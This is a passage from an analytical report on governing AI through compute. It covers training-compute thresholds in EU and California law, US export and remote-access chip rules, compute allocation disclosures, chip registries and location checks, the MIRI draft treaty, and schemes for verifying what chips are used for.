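For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training data, this gives

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The developer would have to notify the Commission, but the model would use only about a third of the compute that brings a developer under California's law. Meta's Llama 3 405B is a real model of this size, and the Austrian regulator estimates that training it took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, according to Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*.

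The formula can mislead outsiders, because many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek's V3, from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion per token, and DeepSeek says it trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens. A regulator who knew only the model's advertised size would put all the parameters into the formula and get about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, well over the EU threshold. The correct figure, using only the active parameters, is about 3.3 × 10²⁴, which is 18 times lower and well below the threshold.

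The other method starts from the chips, as in the earlier example of a 100-day run. If each chip performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 100,000 chips reach California's threshold in

10²⁶ ÷ (100,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 million seconds

or about 29 days. Reaching the EU's threshold in the same time takes 10,000 chips.

### The federal rules that came and went

The 10²⁶ threshold comes from President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023. Companies training a model above it had to tell the federal government about the training, the protection of the weights and the results of safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³.

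The order also required reports from anyone with a cluster whose theoretical speed reached 10²⁰ operations a second. The cluster in the calculation above, with 100,000 chips at 10¹⁵ operations a second each, meets that threshold, so its owner could have trained a reportable model in about a month. The reporting duty ended when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, because Congress had never put it into law.

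Identity checks on cloud customers had a similar history. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers' identities and report any who were training a large model that could help with malicious cyber activity. It had not finalised the proposal when the administration changed a year later.

Chinese companies were renting the advanced chips they could not buy. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) traces this to a rule of October 2023, which barred exports of advanced chips to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China but did not expressly mention renting. The export rule of November 2026 closes the gap by requiring suppliers to find out who uses the chips. The Commerce Department now maintains that the 2023 rule always covered renting.

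If a foreign data centre cannot or will not identify its customers, the supplier must treat this as a warning sign and resolve it before shipping. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that a supplier needs a licence if the data centre's chips will train models for companies the rule restricts, so a Chinese firm cannot avoid the rule by having someone else do the training.

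The rule's limit of about 750 H100s is just below the roughly 790 needed to reach the EU's threshold in a year, so a Chinese customer that stays within the limit at one site could not come close to California's much higher threshold. But the limit covers only a single data centre, or several that share computing resources or workloads, so a customer could apparently rent 700 chips at each of five unconnected sites without exceeding it.

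Suppliers keep much of what they learn about these customers in their own files unless they apply for a licence, and the government expects only about a hundred more applications a year, according to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*. ChinaTalk also notes that the rule omits data centres inside the United States, so it does not cover a Chinese company renting chips in Virginia, although ChinaTalk expects the government to clarify this. The 2024 proposal would have identified that customer.

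The legal basis for the rule is open to challenge. The Commerce Department used to advise that the export rules did not cover selling computing capacity, because the seller ships nothing to the customer. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) cites that advice and adds that the department had since lobbied for a law on remote access, apparently because it thought it needed one. A data-centre company could use both points to contest the rule in court.

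### Why a fixed threshold loses its grip

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. Suppose that efficiency triples every year. A model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would then take a tenth as much after

log 10 ÷ log 3 ≈ 2.1 years

A capability that now takes enough compute to bring its developer under California's law would therefore take only the EU's threshold amount in about two years, and less than that a year later.

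A yearly tripling in algorithmic efficiency is a reasonable guess. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, which is slightly slower than tripling. The range was five to 14 months, so a tenfold fall in the compute needed could take 1.4 to 3.9 years, and a legislature could easily spend that long revising a threshold.

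Developers can also improve a model's answers by using more compute after training, for example by having the model work through a problem at length before answering, as many current models do. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so the model with 400 billion parameters uses about 8 × 10¹⁴ operations to write 1,000 tokens and 8 × 10¹⁷ to write a million. The longer attempt may solve a problem that the shorter one could not, and it uses about one 45-millionth of the compute that trained the model. Neither the EU nor California counts this compute towards a model's total, though the EU does count compute used to generate outputs privately if the developer then trains on them.

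Distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on a larger one's outputs, can give a model below a compute threshold some of the larger model's abilities. The EU's guidelines don't count the compute used to train the larger model. For example, a model with 30 billion parameters might train on 15 trillion tokens, one trillion of them generated by the 400-billion-parameter model. Training would take 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP and generating the trillion tokens would take 0.8 × 10²⁴. The total is about a third of the EU threshold, although training the larger model took ten times as much. New York's legislature anticipated this problem, and the version of the RAISE Act that it passed in 2025 covered some distilled models.

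Distillation matters especially for foreign developers. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn so much from American work. Distillation is only part of that advantage, which also comes from published research, leaked ideas and copying methods that American companies have shown to work. All of these reduce the compute a follower needs.

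Governments could adjust their thresholds, and the AI Act obliges the Commission to do so when necessary for the figure to "reflect the state of the art". The most advanced models use ever more compute, so a threshold meant to identify them has to rise. That could be the wrong direction if the worry is a particular ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, because the threshold then has to fall as models need less compute to gain that ability. A single threshold therefore cannot serve both purposes for long.

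### Whether compute is still a useful filter

Sara Hooker, who led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, argues against compute thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She says the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly, so governments cannot know in advance at what level of compute danger begins. She cites Falcon, a 180-billion-parameter model that much smaller models soon outperformed. If governments use thresholds anyway, she recommends adjusting them as the field changes and combining compute with other measures of risk.

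Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler accept much of this in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) but defend compute as a first filter. They argue that crossing a threshold should lead to closer scrutiny, and that tests of the model should then determine what safeguards it needs. Developers can easily calculate compute before they train a model, but they can't test its abilities until it exists. A high threshold also spares most developers this scrutiny, because few can afford that much compute.

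*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024) gives another reason to examine the largest models even when nobody has found anything wrong with them. More capable models are likely to have dangerous abilities that nobody has seen yet. A list of known dangerous abilities would miss these, but regulators could at least use a compute threshold to decide which models to examine.

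Hooker's objection is strongest against a law that treats every model below the threshold as safe. It is weaker against the EU's law, which lets developers above the threshold contest their classification and lets the Commission add models from below it. The Commission can add a model only if it knows the model exists. It could probably spot a powerful distilled model on public sale, but it is unlikely to find one that a company uses privately. So compute seems a sound way to decide which developers to question first, as long as nobody treats low compute as evidence of safety.

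### Verified compute allocation disclosures

All of these thresholds apply to individual models. The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, proposed in November 2026 that companies instead report how they divide up all their compute. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) presents this as a first step towards pacing, by which he means delaying when AI reaches a given level of capability.

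He argues that delaying large training runs would not be enough, because researchers would keep improving their methods in the meantime and progress could jump once the runs resumed. Rivals could also steal the unused improvements. Slowing research on these methods requires information about the many smaller experiments that the EU's counting method leaves out.

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, set out the procedure:

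1. The company logs every workload, recording who ran it, on which type of chip, when and for how many chip-hours. Research entries include the code and datasets. Inference entries include the model and the number of tokens, and usually a transcript, unless the customer's data may not be kept.
2. The company converts the chip-hours into a common unit, such as the equivalent hours on an H100. AI tools and staff then sort the workloads by purpose, and the company estimates how much of its compute was idle.
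3. The company publishes the resulting shares, perhaps every two weeks.
4. An outside auditor verifies the disclosure.

They illustrate the result with an invented company:

| Use of compute | Share |
|---|---|
| Research and training that make models more capable | 64% |
| Serving customers, where the outputs later feed into training | 2% |
| Serving customers, otherwise | 19% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% |
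| Research with little effect on capabilities | 4% |
| Idle | 7% |

The first two rows total 66 percent. In a second example, a company that is pacing spends 20 percent on capabilities and 51 percent on serving customers.

The hardest part is deciding what counts as capabilities work. Dean and Larsen include anything that makes models more capable, even if it also makes them safer. They admit that a precise definition is difficult, but think the exact boundary matters little as long as companies cannot make large gains in capability with compute used for work outside the definition.

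The company would keep the detailed logs. The public would see the shares, the method, the conversion rates between chips, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. The public would also see descriptions of perhaps 30 projects the company had classed as having little effect on capabilities, chosen at random in proportion to the compute they used. If a tenth of that compute were really going to capabilities work, the chance that at least one of 30 independent picks was a mislabelled project would be 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96 percent. If only a fiftieth were, the chance would be about 45 percent. Someone would still have to recognise the mislabelled project from the company's own description.

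According to Lifland, auditing compute, like verifying a treaty, involves both checking declared uses and looking for undeclared ones. To find undeclared uses, the auditor has to look beyond the company's own logs.

Dean and Larsen concede that their basic procedure is not robust enough to verify a slowdown. They claim that additional measures could limit the error to about 6 percent, even if companies had strong incentives to cheat. That would be easily accurate enough to tell a company using 66 percent of its compute for capabilities from one using 20 percent, but the estimate rests on argument rather than a trial at a company.

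However, the same error could hide a lot of compute at a large company. ChinaTalk puts Anthropic's compute at the end of 2025 at about 1.2 million H100 equivalents. If the error means 6 percent of all compute, it would equal 72,000 of these, which could perform 10²⁶ operations in about 40 days. These disclosures could therefore show that a company had changed its priorities, but they could not rule out a single forbidden training run.

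The proposal could start under existing law. Dean and Larsen suggest that companies first include the disclosures in the safety frameworks they publish under SB 53. Companies would later make them in documents such as financial reports, where false statements carry real liability. California has also passed the first American laws on who may audit AI companies, although Mondaq notes that they do not require any company to be audited.

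### What reporting can establish without a global body

A single regulator can learn a good deal by checking a developer's own figures against each other. Suppose a company tells the Commission it trained the 400-billion-parameter model on 16,000 chips. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second per chip, the training should have taken about 65 days. If the energy records show the chips running at full load for 150 days, the regulator can ask what they were doing for the other 85. There may be an innocent reason, such as failed runs or other experiments.

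Regulators can also share the figures companies report to them, if their confidentiality rules allow it. A company that had reported 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP to the EU would then struggle to claim in California that it was below the state's threshold. Neither regulator would need to inspect anything in the other's territory, and a third could join later without a treaty.

This works for companies that want to sell in those markets, so it suits incident reporting and the mutual recognition of safety tests quite well. It is much weaker as a check on a cap, because the developers most likely to break one include military programmes and companies that sell only at home, which may have no reason to report to a foreign government. A company could also report false parameters, tokens, chips and dates that are consistent with each other. To detect this, a regulator would need evidence from someone other than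 the developer, such as the firms that made, sold or housed the chips.

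## Counting and locating AI chips

The companies that make and sell AI chips keep records that developers cannot easily falsify. An international body or rival government that wants to use those records has to track new chips from the factory to the data centre and find the millions of chips that companies already own. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) conclude that tracking new chips is feasible today, but finding existing ones is very hard when they are at small sites. (A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the most common kind of AI chip.) They assessed only technical feasibility and left out law, commerce and national sovereignty, any of which could be a bigger obstacle.

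### From the factory to the data centre

Tracking would start with production records. A specialised plant packages each AI chip's processor together with several stacks of very fast memory. TSMC dominates both processor manufacturing and packaging, and only three firms (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make the memory. An inspector with access to all their records could compare them. Suppose the memory makers deliver 6 million stacks for a chip that uses six, and the packaging plant reports 900,000 finished chips. Those chips account for 5.4 million stacks. The remaining 600,000 are enough for another 100,000 chips, so the plant would have to show that it still has those stacks or has scrapped them.

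Each finished chip can carry a serial number, and a registry can link it to an owner and an address. Owners would notify the registry before selling or moving chips, and inspectors could watch shipments leave or arrive. This would expose chips that leave one site and never reach the next. Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include a registry of locations, but only three include inspections inside chip factories. One of the three, by Wasil and colleagues (2024), also includes the use of financial intelligence.

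Inspectors then have to check the registry against the chips in each data centre. They can visit the site, count the chips and install cameras so that none are removed unnoticed. They can also put tamper-evident seals on the racks, as nuclear inspectors do with their equipment. A random sample of serial numbers can be enough to reveal missing chips. If 1 percent of a site's chips are missing, a random check of 300 registry entries has a 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or roughly 95 percent, chance of including at least one of them.

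Scher and Thiergart, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, note that physical inspections could start immediately because they need no new technology. However, a government would have to let foreign inspectors into its data centres.

### Checking location from a distance

A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a chip responds to a server within 3 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 600 kilometres there and back, so the chip is at most 300 kilometres away. Slow equipment or an indirect cable route can make the chip seem further away than it is, but not closer.

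The chip signs its answer to a location check with a secret key, which shows that the right chip replied. Scher and Thiergart describe building this into new chips, or into a second processor next to an existing one. No inspector has to enter the building, and the check can reveal only the chip's general location, which may suit a government that wants to keep its sites private. The main weakness is that anyone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else.

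The most accurate checks place a chip to within about 20 miles, according to an estimate by the research centre CSET cited in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). This is good enough for export controls, where officials mainly want to know which country a chip is in. Southern China is nearly 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so a signal from a server in Singapore would take at least about 20 milliseconds to reach a chip there and return. But 20-mile accuracy is poorly suited to a treaty that ties each chip to one inspected building, because an undeclared data centre could be in the same town.

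A commercial version already exists. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence tool, according to Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026). The tool runs on the servers, reads data from the chips and sends it to Nvidia. On the two newest generations of chips, it also uses cryptography to confirm that the hardware is genuine, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the tool uses signal delay to assess location.

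Nvidia has given no start date and, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, has not disclosed any penalties. Koopmanschap and Barten use figures from the research group Epoch AI, which counts 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. The tool covers just over 100,000 chips, or about half a percent of that total.

An American company runs this system to help its customers pass American audits. The Chinese government gets no information from it about data centres in Virginia, and would have little reason to trust that information if it did. A version for a treaty would need keys, software and servers that both sides had examined.

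### Finding sites that nobody declared

Registries and location checks work only on chips that somebody has declared. A government can try to find undeclared chips by looking for the buildings that house them. Analysts usually measure a site's computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that would match its speed.

Satellites locate AI chips best at large sites, where removing the heat takes visible equipment. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and usually needs tall cooling towers or large water-cooled plant, which look out of proportion to such a small building. A site with 1,000 has cooling equipment like that of a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 fits into a 12-metre container. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an automatic classifier of satellite images that found every data centre in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed the four below.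 The sample was small, and intelligence agencies may do better. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their estimated detection threshold of 10,000 H100-equivalents rests on this analysis alone.

Aircraft and drones take much sharper pictures, but a state can refuse to let them into its airspace. Electricity records can reveal a site that uses a lot of power at a steady rate day and night. Cryptocurrency mines also use power this way, and the United States alone has 137 known ones, so this pattern is a reason to visit a site but doesn't prove that it holds AI chips.

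Another approach is to trace the chips to their buyers. Of the 20.2 million chips it counted, Epoch AI could place only 15 percent in particular buildings, though it looked only for large buildings. It could trace 15.7 million, or 78 percent, to the company that owns them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China as a whole and the rest to smaller or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these, leaving around a million unaccounted for. That gives a very loose upper limit on the size of any secret cluster.

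| Method | What it detects | Access it needs | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production records and serial numbers | Chips that leave the factory unrecorded | Records of a few manufacturers and visits to their plants | Feasible now, but no international body has the access |
| Registry and transfer notices | Chips that disappear between owners or sites | Reports from every owner above a set size | Feasible now, but no international registry exists |
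| On-site counts, seals and cameras | Chips missing from a declared site | Entry to the data centre | Feasible now |
| Signal-delay checks | Chips in the wrong country or region | Suitable hardware or software at the site, and a connection to it | In commercial use, but not yet secure against a determined state |
| Satellites | Sites above roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents | None | In use |
| Aircraft and drones | The same sites in more detail | Permission to fly over them | Available |
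| Electricity records | Large, steady power use | Help from electricity companies | Feasible now, with follow-up visits |

### The MIRI draft agreement

In November 2025, four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group, published the most demanding plan for tracking chips, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. MIRI fears that superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone. The plan would stop the development of more capable general AI, possibly for decades, but let people keep using existing models.

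The United States and China would lead a coalition open to all countries. They would be the initial members of its Executive Council, which would act by consensus. A technical body would do the daily work, and either country could veto its decisions. Its rules for training depend on the amount of computation:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | The developer reports the run in advance with its code and data, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve it in writing |
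| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Further training of an older model above 10²³ FLOP | Prohibited |

The technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medical technology or self-driving cars. The cap is low even by the standards of 2024, when DeepSeek used about three times as much compute to train V3.

To enforce these limits, the draft regulates "covered chip clusters". A set of chips is covered if its combined speed exceeds that of 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, or if its combined memory exceeds 1,280 gigabytes. Chips count as one set if they are in the same place, connected by fast links, or working on the same job.

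Each country would have 120 days to find all its covered clusters and bring them into declared sites. It would also give the technical body a register of the chips' locations, types, quantities, serial numbers and connections, and update it at least every 90 days. Anyone who wanted to move AI chips would have to give 14 days' notice and wait for approval. A broken chip would count as working until officials had certified its destruction.

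Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Owners of small clusters might have to move their chips into a larger centre and use them remotely. The MIRI researchers don't consider this much of a burden because cloud customers already work this way.

The technical body would track new chips from fabrication to installation. A factory it could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips, and the Council could limit how many the world produced each year. Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips to countries outside the agreement.

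Members would accept continuous verification at the declared sites, because counting the chips there would not be enough. This could include resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power, heat and network traffic, and checks on the workloads. If the technical body still could not tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off, and inspectors would make sure they stayed off. The draft also allows for a mechanism in the chips that would let the Council disable them remotely.

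Military and intelligence sites could have more automated monitoring and fewer visits by foreigners than other sites. This would make the agreement easier to sign, but these are the sites a rival would most want to see.

The MIRI researchers accept that finding every cluster would be hard. They think sites with 100,000 chips are easy to locate and sites with 10,000 are probably fairly easy. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect serious difficulty below 100. They still chose a threshold of 16 chips, because a cluster that size would take two years to reach the 10²⁴ cap even under favourable conditions.

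The distance between 16 and 10,000 is the biggest practical problem with the plan. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second per chip, an undeclared site with 10,000 chips, about the smallest that satellites reliably find, would reach the cap in

10²⁴ ÷ (10,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 250,000 seconds

or about three days. A site a tenth of that size would take about a month. With a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP, which Miotti and colleagues proposed in an earlier plan, the larger site would need nearly eight years. Satellites could therefore do much of the work of enforcing Miotti's cap and very little of the work of enforcing MIRI's. But a cap a thousand times higher would also permit models that the MIRI researchers consider far too dangerous.

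For chips that satellites can't detect, the draft relies on sales records, compulsory reporting, interviews with technicians and police investigations. The country under inspection controls most of these. The MIRI researchers concede that these methods may not be enough if a government sabotages its own search, so they add whistleblowers, foreign intelligence and short-notice "challenge" inspections.

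A slower schedule might suit inspectors better. The researchers suggest that countries could have ten days to declare sites with more than 100,000 chips, and another 30 days to declare those with more than 10,000. They worry that this would also give governments more time to hide chips.

### Pending law and smuggled chips

No treaty of this kind is under negotiation, and US law does not yet require exported chips to report their location. The Chip Security Act would add that requirement. The original bill of May 2025 would have given companies six months to put a "location verification mechanism" on advanced chips subject to export controls, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Cotton Introduces Bill to Safeguard Advanced AI Chips*. Exporters would also have had to tell the Commerce Department if chips had ended up in the wrong place or someone had tampered with them. The House Foreign Affairs Committee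 later passed the bill, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, cites unnamed sources who said that the last congressional leader whose approval the Chip Security Act needed agreed on 3 December 2026 to include it in the annual defence bill. Congress still had to release and pass the final defence package, but it has passed one every year for half a century, so the act now has a good chance of becoming law. Eastland reports that the act would accept either location tracking or "inventory monitoring", so the Commerce Department might be able to accept regular counts instead of a signal from each chip.

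Nvidia and other companies had argued, through an industry group, that chip tracking was untested and might be technically infeasible. Nvidia then required some customers to use its own tracking tool, three days before its chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified in the Senate. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* suggests that the move could ease some of the lawmakers' concerns. The move also weakens the argument that tracking might be infeasible.

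The Senate has separately passed the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, which would pay whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the fines collected from smugglers, *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* reports. The House has not yet voted on it. Rewards could be cheap compared with hardware. They would also work for chips of any age, because large-scale smuggling involves brokers, drivers and technicians who might report it.

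There is good evidence that AI chips are being smuggled, but nobody has published a reliable count. US prosecutors have charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China, and in November 2025 they indicted three Chinese nationals over shipments through Thailand and Malaysia. These are allegations until a court decides. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes claims that Megaspeed, a large Nvidia customer in Singapore, helped supply restricted chips to China. The Commerce Department investigated Megaspeed for months before the case went to the Justice Department, and put the company on a trade blacklist on 23 November 2026.

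The office of Senator Mike Rounds, who sponsored the whistleblower bill, says that reports have identified at least eight Chinese smuggling networks with transactions of more than $100 million each. At the ordinary 2025 price of about $31,000 for an H100, $800 million would buy about 25,000 chips, though smugglers probably charge more. That is just over a thousandth of Epoch's worldwide total, but 25,000 chips in one place could perform 10²⁶ operations, California's threshold, in about four months. The MIRI draft likewise says that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total.

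A location check would help most with chips that a legal buyer passes on to someone in another country. It would do nothing about a Chinese company that rents the chips where they are. The bill also covers only chips that leave the United States.

### The chips that tracking would miss

Chips already in use are the most immediate gap. Nvidia's tool can read the location of an H100, but it can cryptographically confirm that a chip is genuine only on newer models. If a state tracked only newly made chips, the gap would still shrink over time, because AI chips usually last a few years. The MIRI researchers don't want to wait that long, and they also reject voluntary registration because the United States and China would each assume that the other was hiding chips.

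A slower but more serious gap comes from better algorithms. If training efficiency triples every year, the rate that the MIRI researchers assume, a single H100 could do the work of 16 after

log 16 ÷ log 3 ≈ 2.5 years

and home computers would eventually become powerful enough to matter. Koopmanschap and Barten leave consumer chips out of their analysis. The MIRI researchers doubt that anyone could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try. They would restrict research into better training methods instead, which means that a treaty about hardware ends up governing what scientists may study.

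Developers can also spread one training run over several sites. Scher and Thiergart warn that sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could together carry out a large run. Twenty such sites would have 100,000 chips, as many as one giant data centre, and satellites might overlook all of them. They therefore prefer tracking chips to looking for buildings. A complete registry would still show who controlled all the chips, however many buildings they were in. It would also require inspectors to cover fairly small sites, since a building's size would no longer show how large a training run it could contribute to.

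New supply chains are a more distant problem. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody can currently build a factory for frontier AI chips in secret, because such factories are too large and complex. But China is openly developing its own chip industry, and American export controls give it a strong reason to continue. If China joined a treaty, inspectors could work in Chinese factories as well as Taiwanese ones, whereas a tracking system based on American export law would not cover any of the chips China made for itself.

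### When tracking becomes pervasive

Tracking the output of chip factories is not pervasive in the ordinary sense, because the process behind most AI chips probably runs in only two or three TSMC plants, and an inspector there would see commercial secrets but nothing about the public. But production controls can extend beyond AI chips. Under the MIRI draft, the coalition would authorise and track sales to non-members of any chip at least as advanced as the 28-nanometre generation, including those in phones and many cars. A country that stayed out could therefore need permission to import ordinary electronics.

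Registering the places where chips end up affects more people, and the number depends mainly on the minimum size a site must reach to be registered. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, roughly the power that 10,000 H100s use. For sites above 0.1 megawatts, or about 100 H100s, the estimate is 10,000 to 30,000. Most of these sites may do no AI work, but inspectors would have to confirm that. Lowering the minimum from 10,000 chips to 100 would multiply the number of places to check by 8 to 90.

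With a threshold of 10,000 chips, the register would consist largely of technology companies, cloud providers and governments. At a few hundred, it would begin to include universities and, at about the same level or slightly lower, small firms that train their own models. For example, one site that the satellite classifier missed was a university cluster of about half a megawatt, equivalent to around 500 H100s.

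MIRI's limit of 16 H100-equivalents could cover a single research group. Three standard servers with eight H100s each are enough if they are in the same building, and a single eight-chip server from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation exceeds the memory limit. The MIRI researchers point out that few private individuals own this much hardware. But the draft also asks countries to make a reasonable effort to monitor every sale above one H100-equivalent, which would put some individual buyers on record too.

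## Checking what the chips are used for

An inspector can't tell what the chips in a data centre are being used for by looking at them. Suppose inspectors count 10,000 H100s, exactly as the owner declared. Those chips could be running a model that answers customers' questions, or they could be training a new model. A training run on that many chips would reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in about 29 days.

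To tell one use of the chips from another, inspectors need evidence about the computation itself. Measurements of electricity and network traffic give some, but the developer's records give much more if inspectors can catch false ones. Those records also contain trade secrets and customers' data, so the designers of these checks try to limit what inspectors learn. Researchers have tested parts of these checks, mostly in simulation or on small machines.

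### Shavit's scheme

Much of this work goes back to Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), named after a language model that DeepMind trained in 2022. Shavit wanted governments to be able to confirm that nobody was using large numbers of AI chips for a training run that broke agreed rules. Under the proposal, developers would keep their models, data and settings confidential, and consumer devices would not be monitored.

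Readings from a single chip cannot settle the matter, because in a large run each chip handles only a fragment of the model or of the data. Shavit therefore combines evidence from the chips with a record that the developer keeps:

1. Each chip's firmware, its basic built-in software, occasionally takes a snapshot of the weights in the chip's memory and logs a hash of it. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from data. The same weights always give the same hash, but nobody can work backwards from the hash to the weights.
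2. The developer records the training data, the settings and a series of intermediate versions of the model.
3. Inspectors pick chips at random and read their logs. For each fingerprint, the developer has to produce the record of the run it came from.
4. The inspectors check that the developer's saved weights give the logged fingerprint. They then re-run short stretches of the training. Starting from one saved version, they apply the recorded data and settings and see whether they arrive at the next.
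5. If the record holds up, the inspectors use it to check the rule, for example by adding up the operations.

The re-running happens on a cluster that both sides trust, so the weights and data never reach the inspectors' own computers. Shavit also relies on tracking chips through the supply chain, as described in the previous section.

Re-running is meant to stop a developer from inventing a harmless history for a forbidden model. The idea comes from Proof-of-Learning, which Jia and colleagues published in 2021. Proof-of-Learning was not good enough for a treaty, and Shavit left the stronger version the scheme needs as an open problem. *ReplayAudit* (2026), a newer system of the same kind, cites a 2023 security analysis of Proof-of-Learning as a reason to be careful about what a successful re-run establishes.

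### How many chips inspectors would have to check

Inspectors could leave most chips alone. If a forbidden run uses 1,000 chips and inspectors check a random 0.3 percent of all chips, each of the 1,000 has a 99.7 percent chance of escaping. The chance that the inspectors pick at least one of them is

1 − 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

or about 95 percent. Larger runs are easier to catch. Using Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier chips worldwide, a 95 percent chance requires roughly the following:

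| Chips in the forbidden run | Share of all chips to check | Number of chips to check |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 600,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 60,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 6,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 600 |

If an inspectorate had a staff of 250, for example, 60,000 chips would come to 240 for each inspector.

The calculation assumes that inspectors sample from a register that lists every chip. If half of the 1,000 chips were missing from the register, the chance of catching the run would fall to about 78 percent, and if all of them were missing, it would fall to zero.

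It also assumes that each inspected chip would reveal the run. If only one in ten of the 1,000 chips had logged a usable fingerprint, the chance would be

1 − 0.9997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.26

and inspectors would probably miss the run. This second assumption depends on the firmware, which the chip's owner has both the motive and the physical access to alter. Most of the later proposals are attempts to rely less on it.

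### The Oxford proposal

*Verification for International AI Governance*, published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative in July 2025, outlines a scheme in which data centres would install narrow-purpose verification hardware. The states involved would also build a data centre that both sides had verified, for computations that neither could run privately on the other's machines.

The hardware would preserve evidence of what the AI chips did. The verifier would choose some of the declared jobs at random, and the operator would supply the data for them to the jointly trusted data centre. The data centre would re-run the jobs and report whether the results matched.

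The same calculation applies to sampling jobs as to sampling chips. Suppose an operator divides a forbidden training run into 300 jobs and declares them as something else. If the verifier re-runs a random 1 percent of all declared jobs, and re-running a job always exposes a false declaration, the chance of catching at least one is again about 95 percent. The re-runs would use about 1 percent of the original compute if the trusted data centre were equally efficient.

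That shows only that the declared jobs are genuine. The verifier must also know that the chips had no time left for an undeclared one, which Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting. A cluster of 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours available in 30 days. If the operator can account for 7 million of them, 200,000 are left, and at 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second these amount to

200,000 × 3,600 × 4 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 2.9 × 10²³ FLOP

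The site could not have broken a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP in that month. At least 35 such sites would have to pool their unexplained time to do so, but four would be enough to break the MIRI draft's cap of 10²⁴. Leaving almost 3 percent of a site's time unexplained is therefore tolerable under a treaty with the higher cap but a serious weakness under one with the lower cap.

The Oxford researchers deliberately made pessimistic assumptions: that developers could spread large training runs over many small data centres with little loss, that algorithms might improve quickly, and that a treaty might have to cover secret military and intelligence work. Even so, they judged that states could verify rules about computation in data centres after five years of serious effort, and perhaps within a few, though not in 2025. They expected verification of detailed rules about AI-enabled weapons to remain limited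 even after five years.

These are expert judgements about equipment that did not yet exist in the form needed, and the five years begin only once someone starts the work.

### Hardware that two rivals could trust

One approach is to build the check into the AI chip or place it beside the chip. Scher and Thiergart describe a design called FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantee), in which a secure processor sits next to the AI chip, inside an enclosure that can destroy the chip if somebody tampers with it. The processor can save snapshots of the chip's memory, compare them with the declared job, and control which other chips the AI chip communicates with. In November 2024, they thought engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips, but they warned that the vast majority of the methods they surveyed needed years of research.

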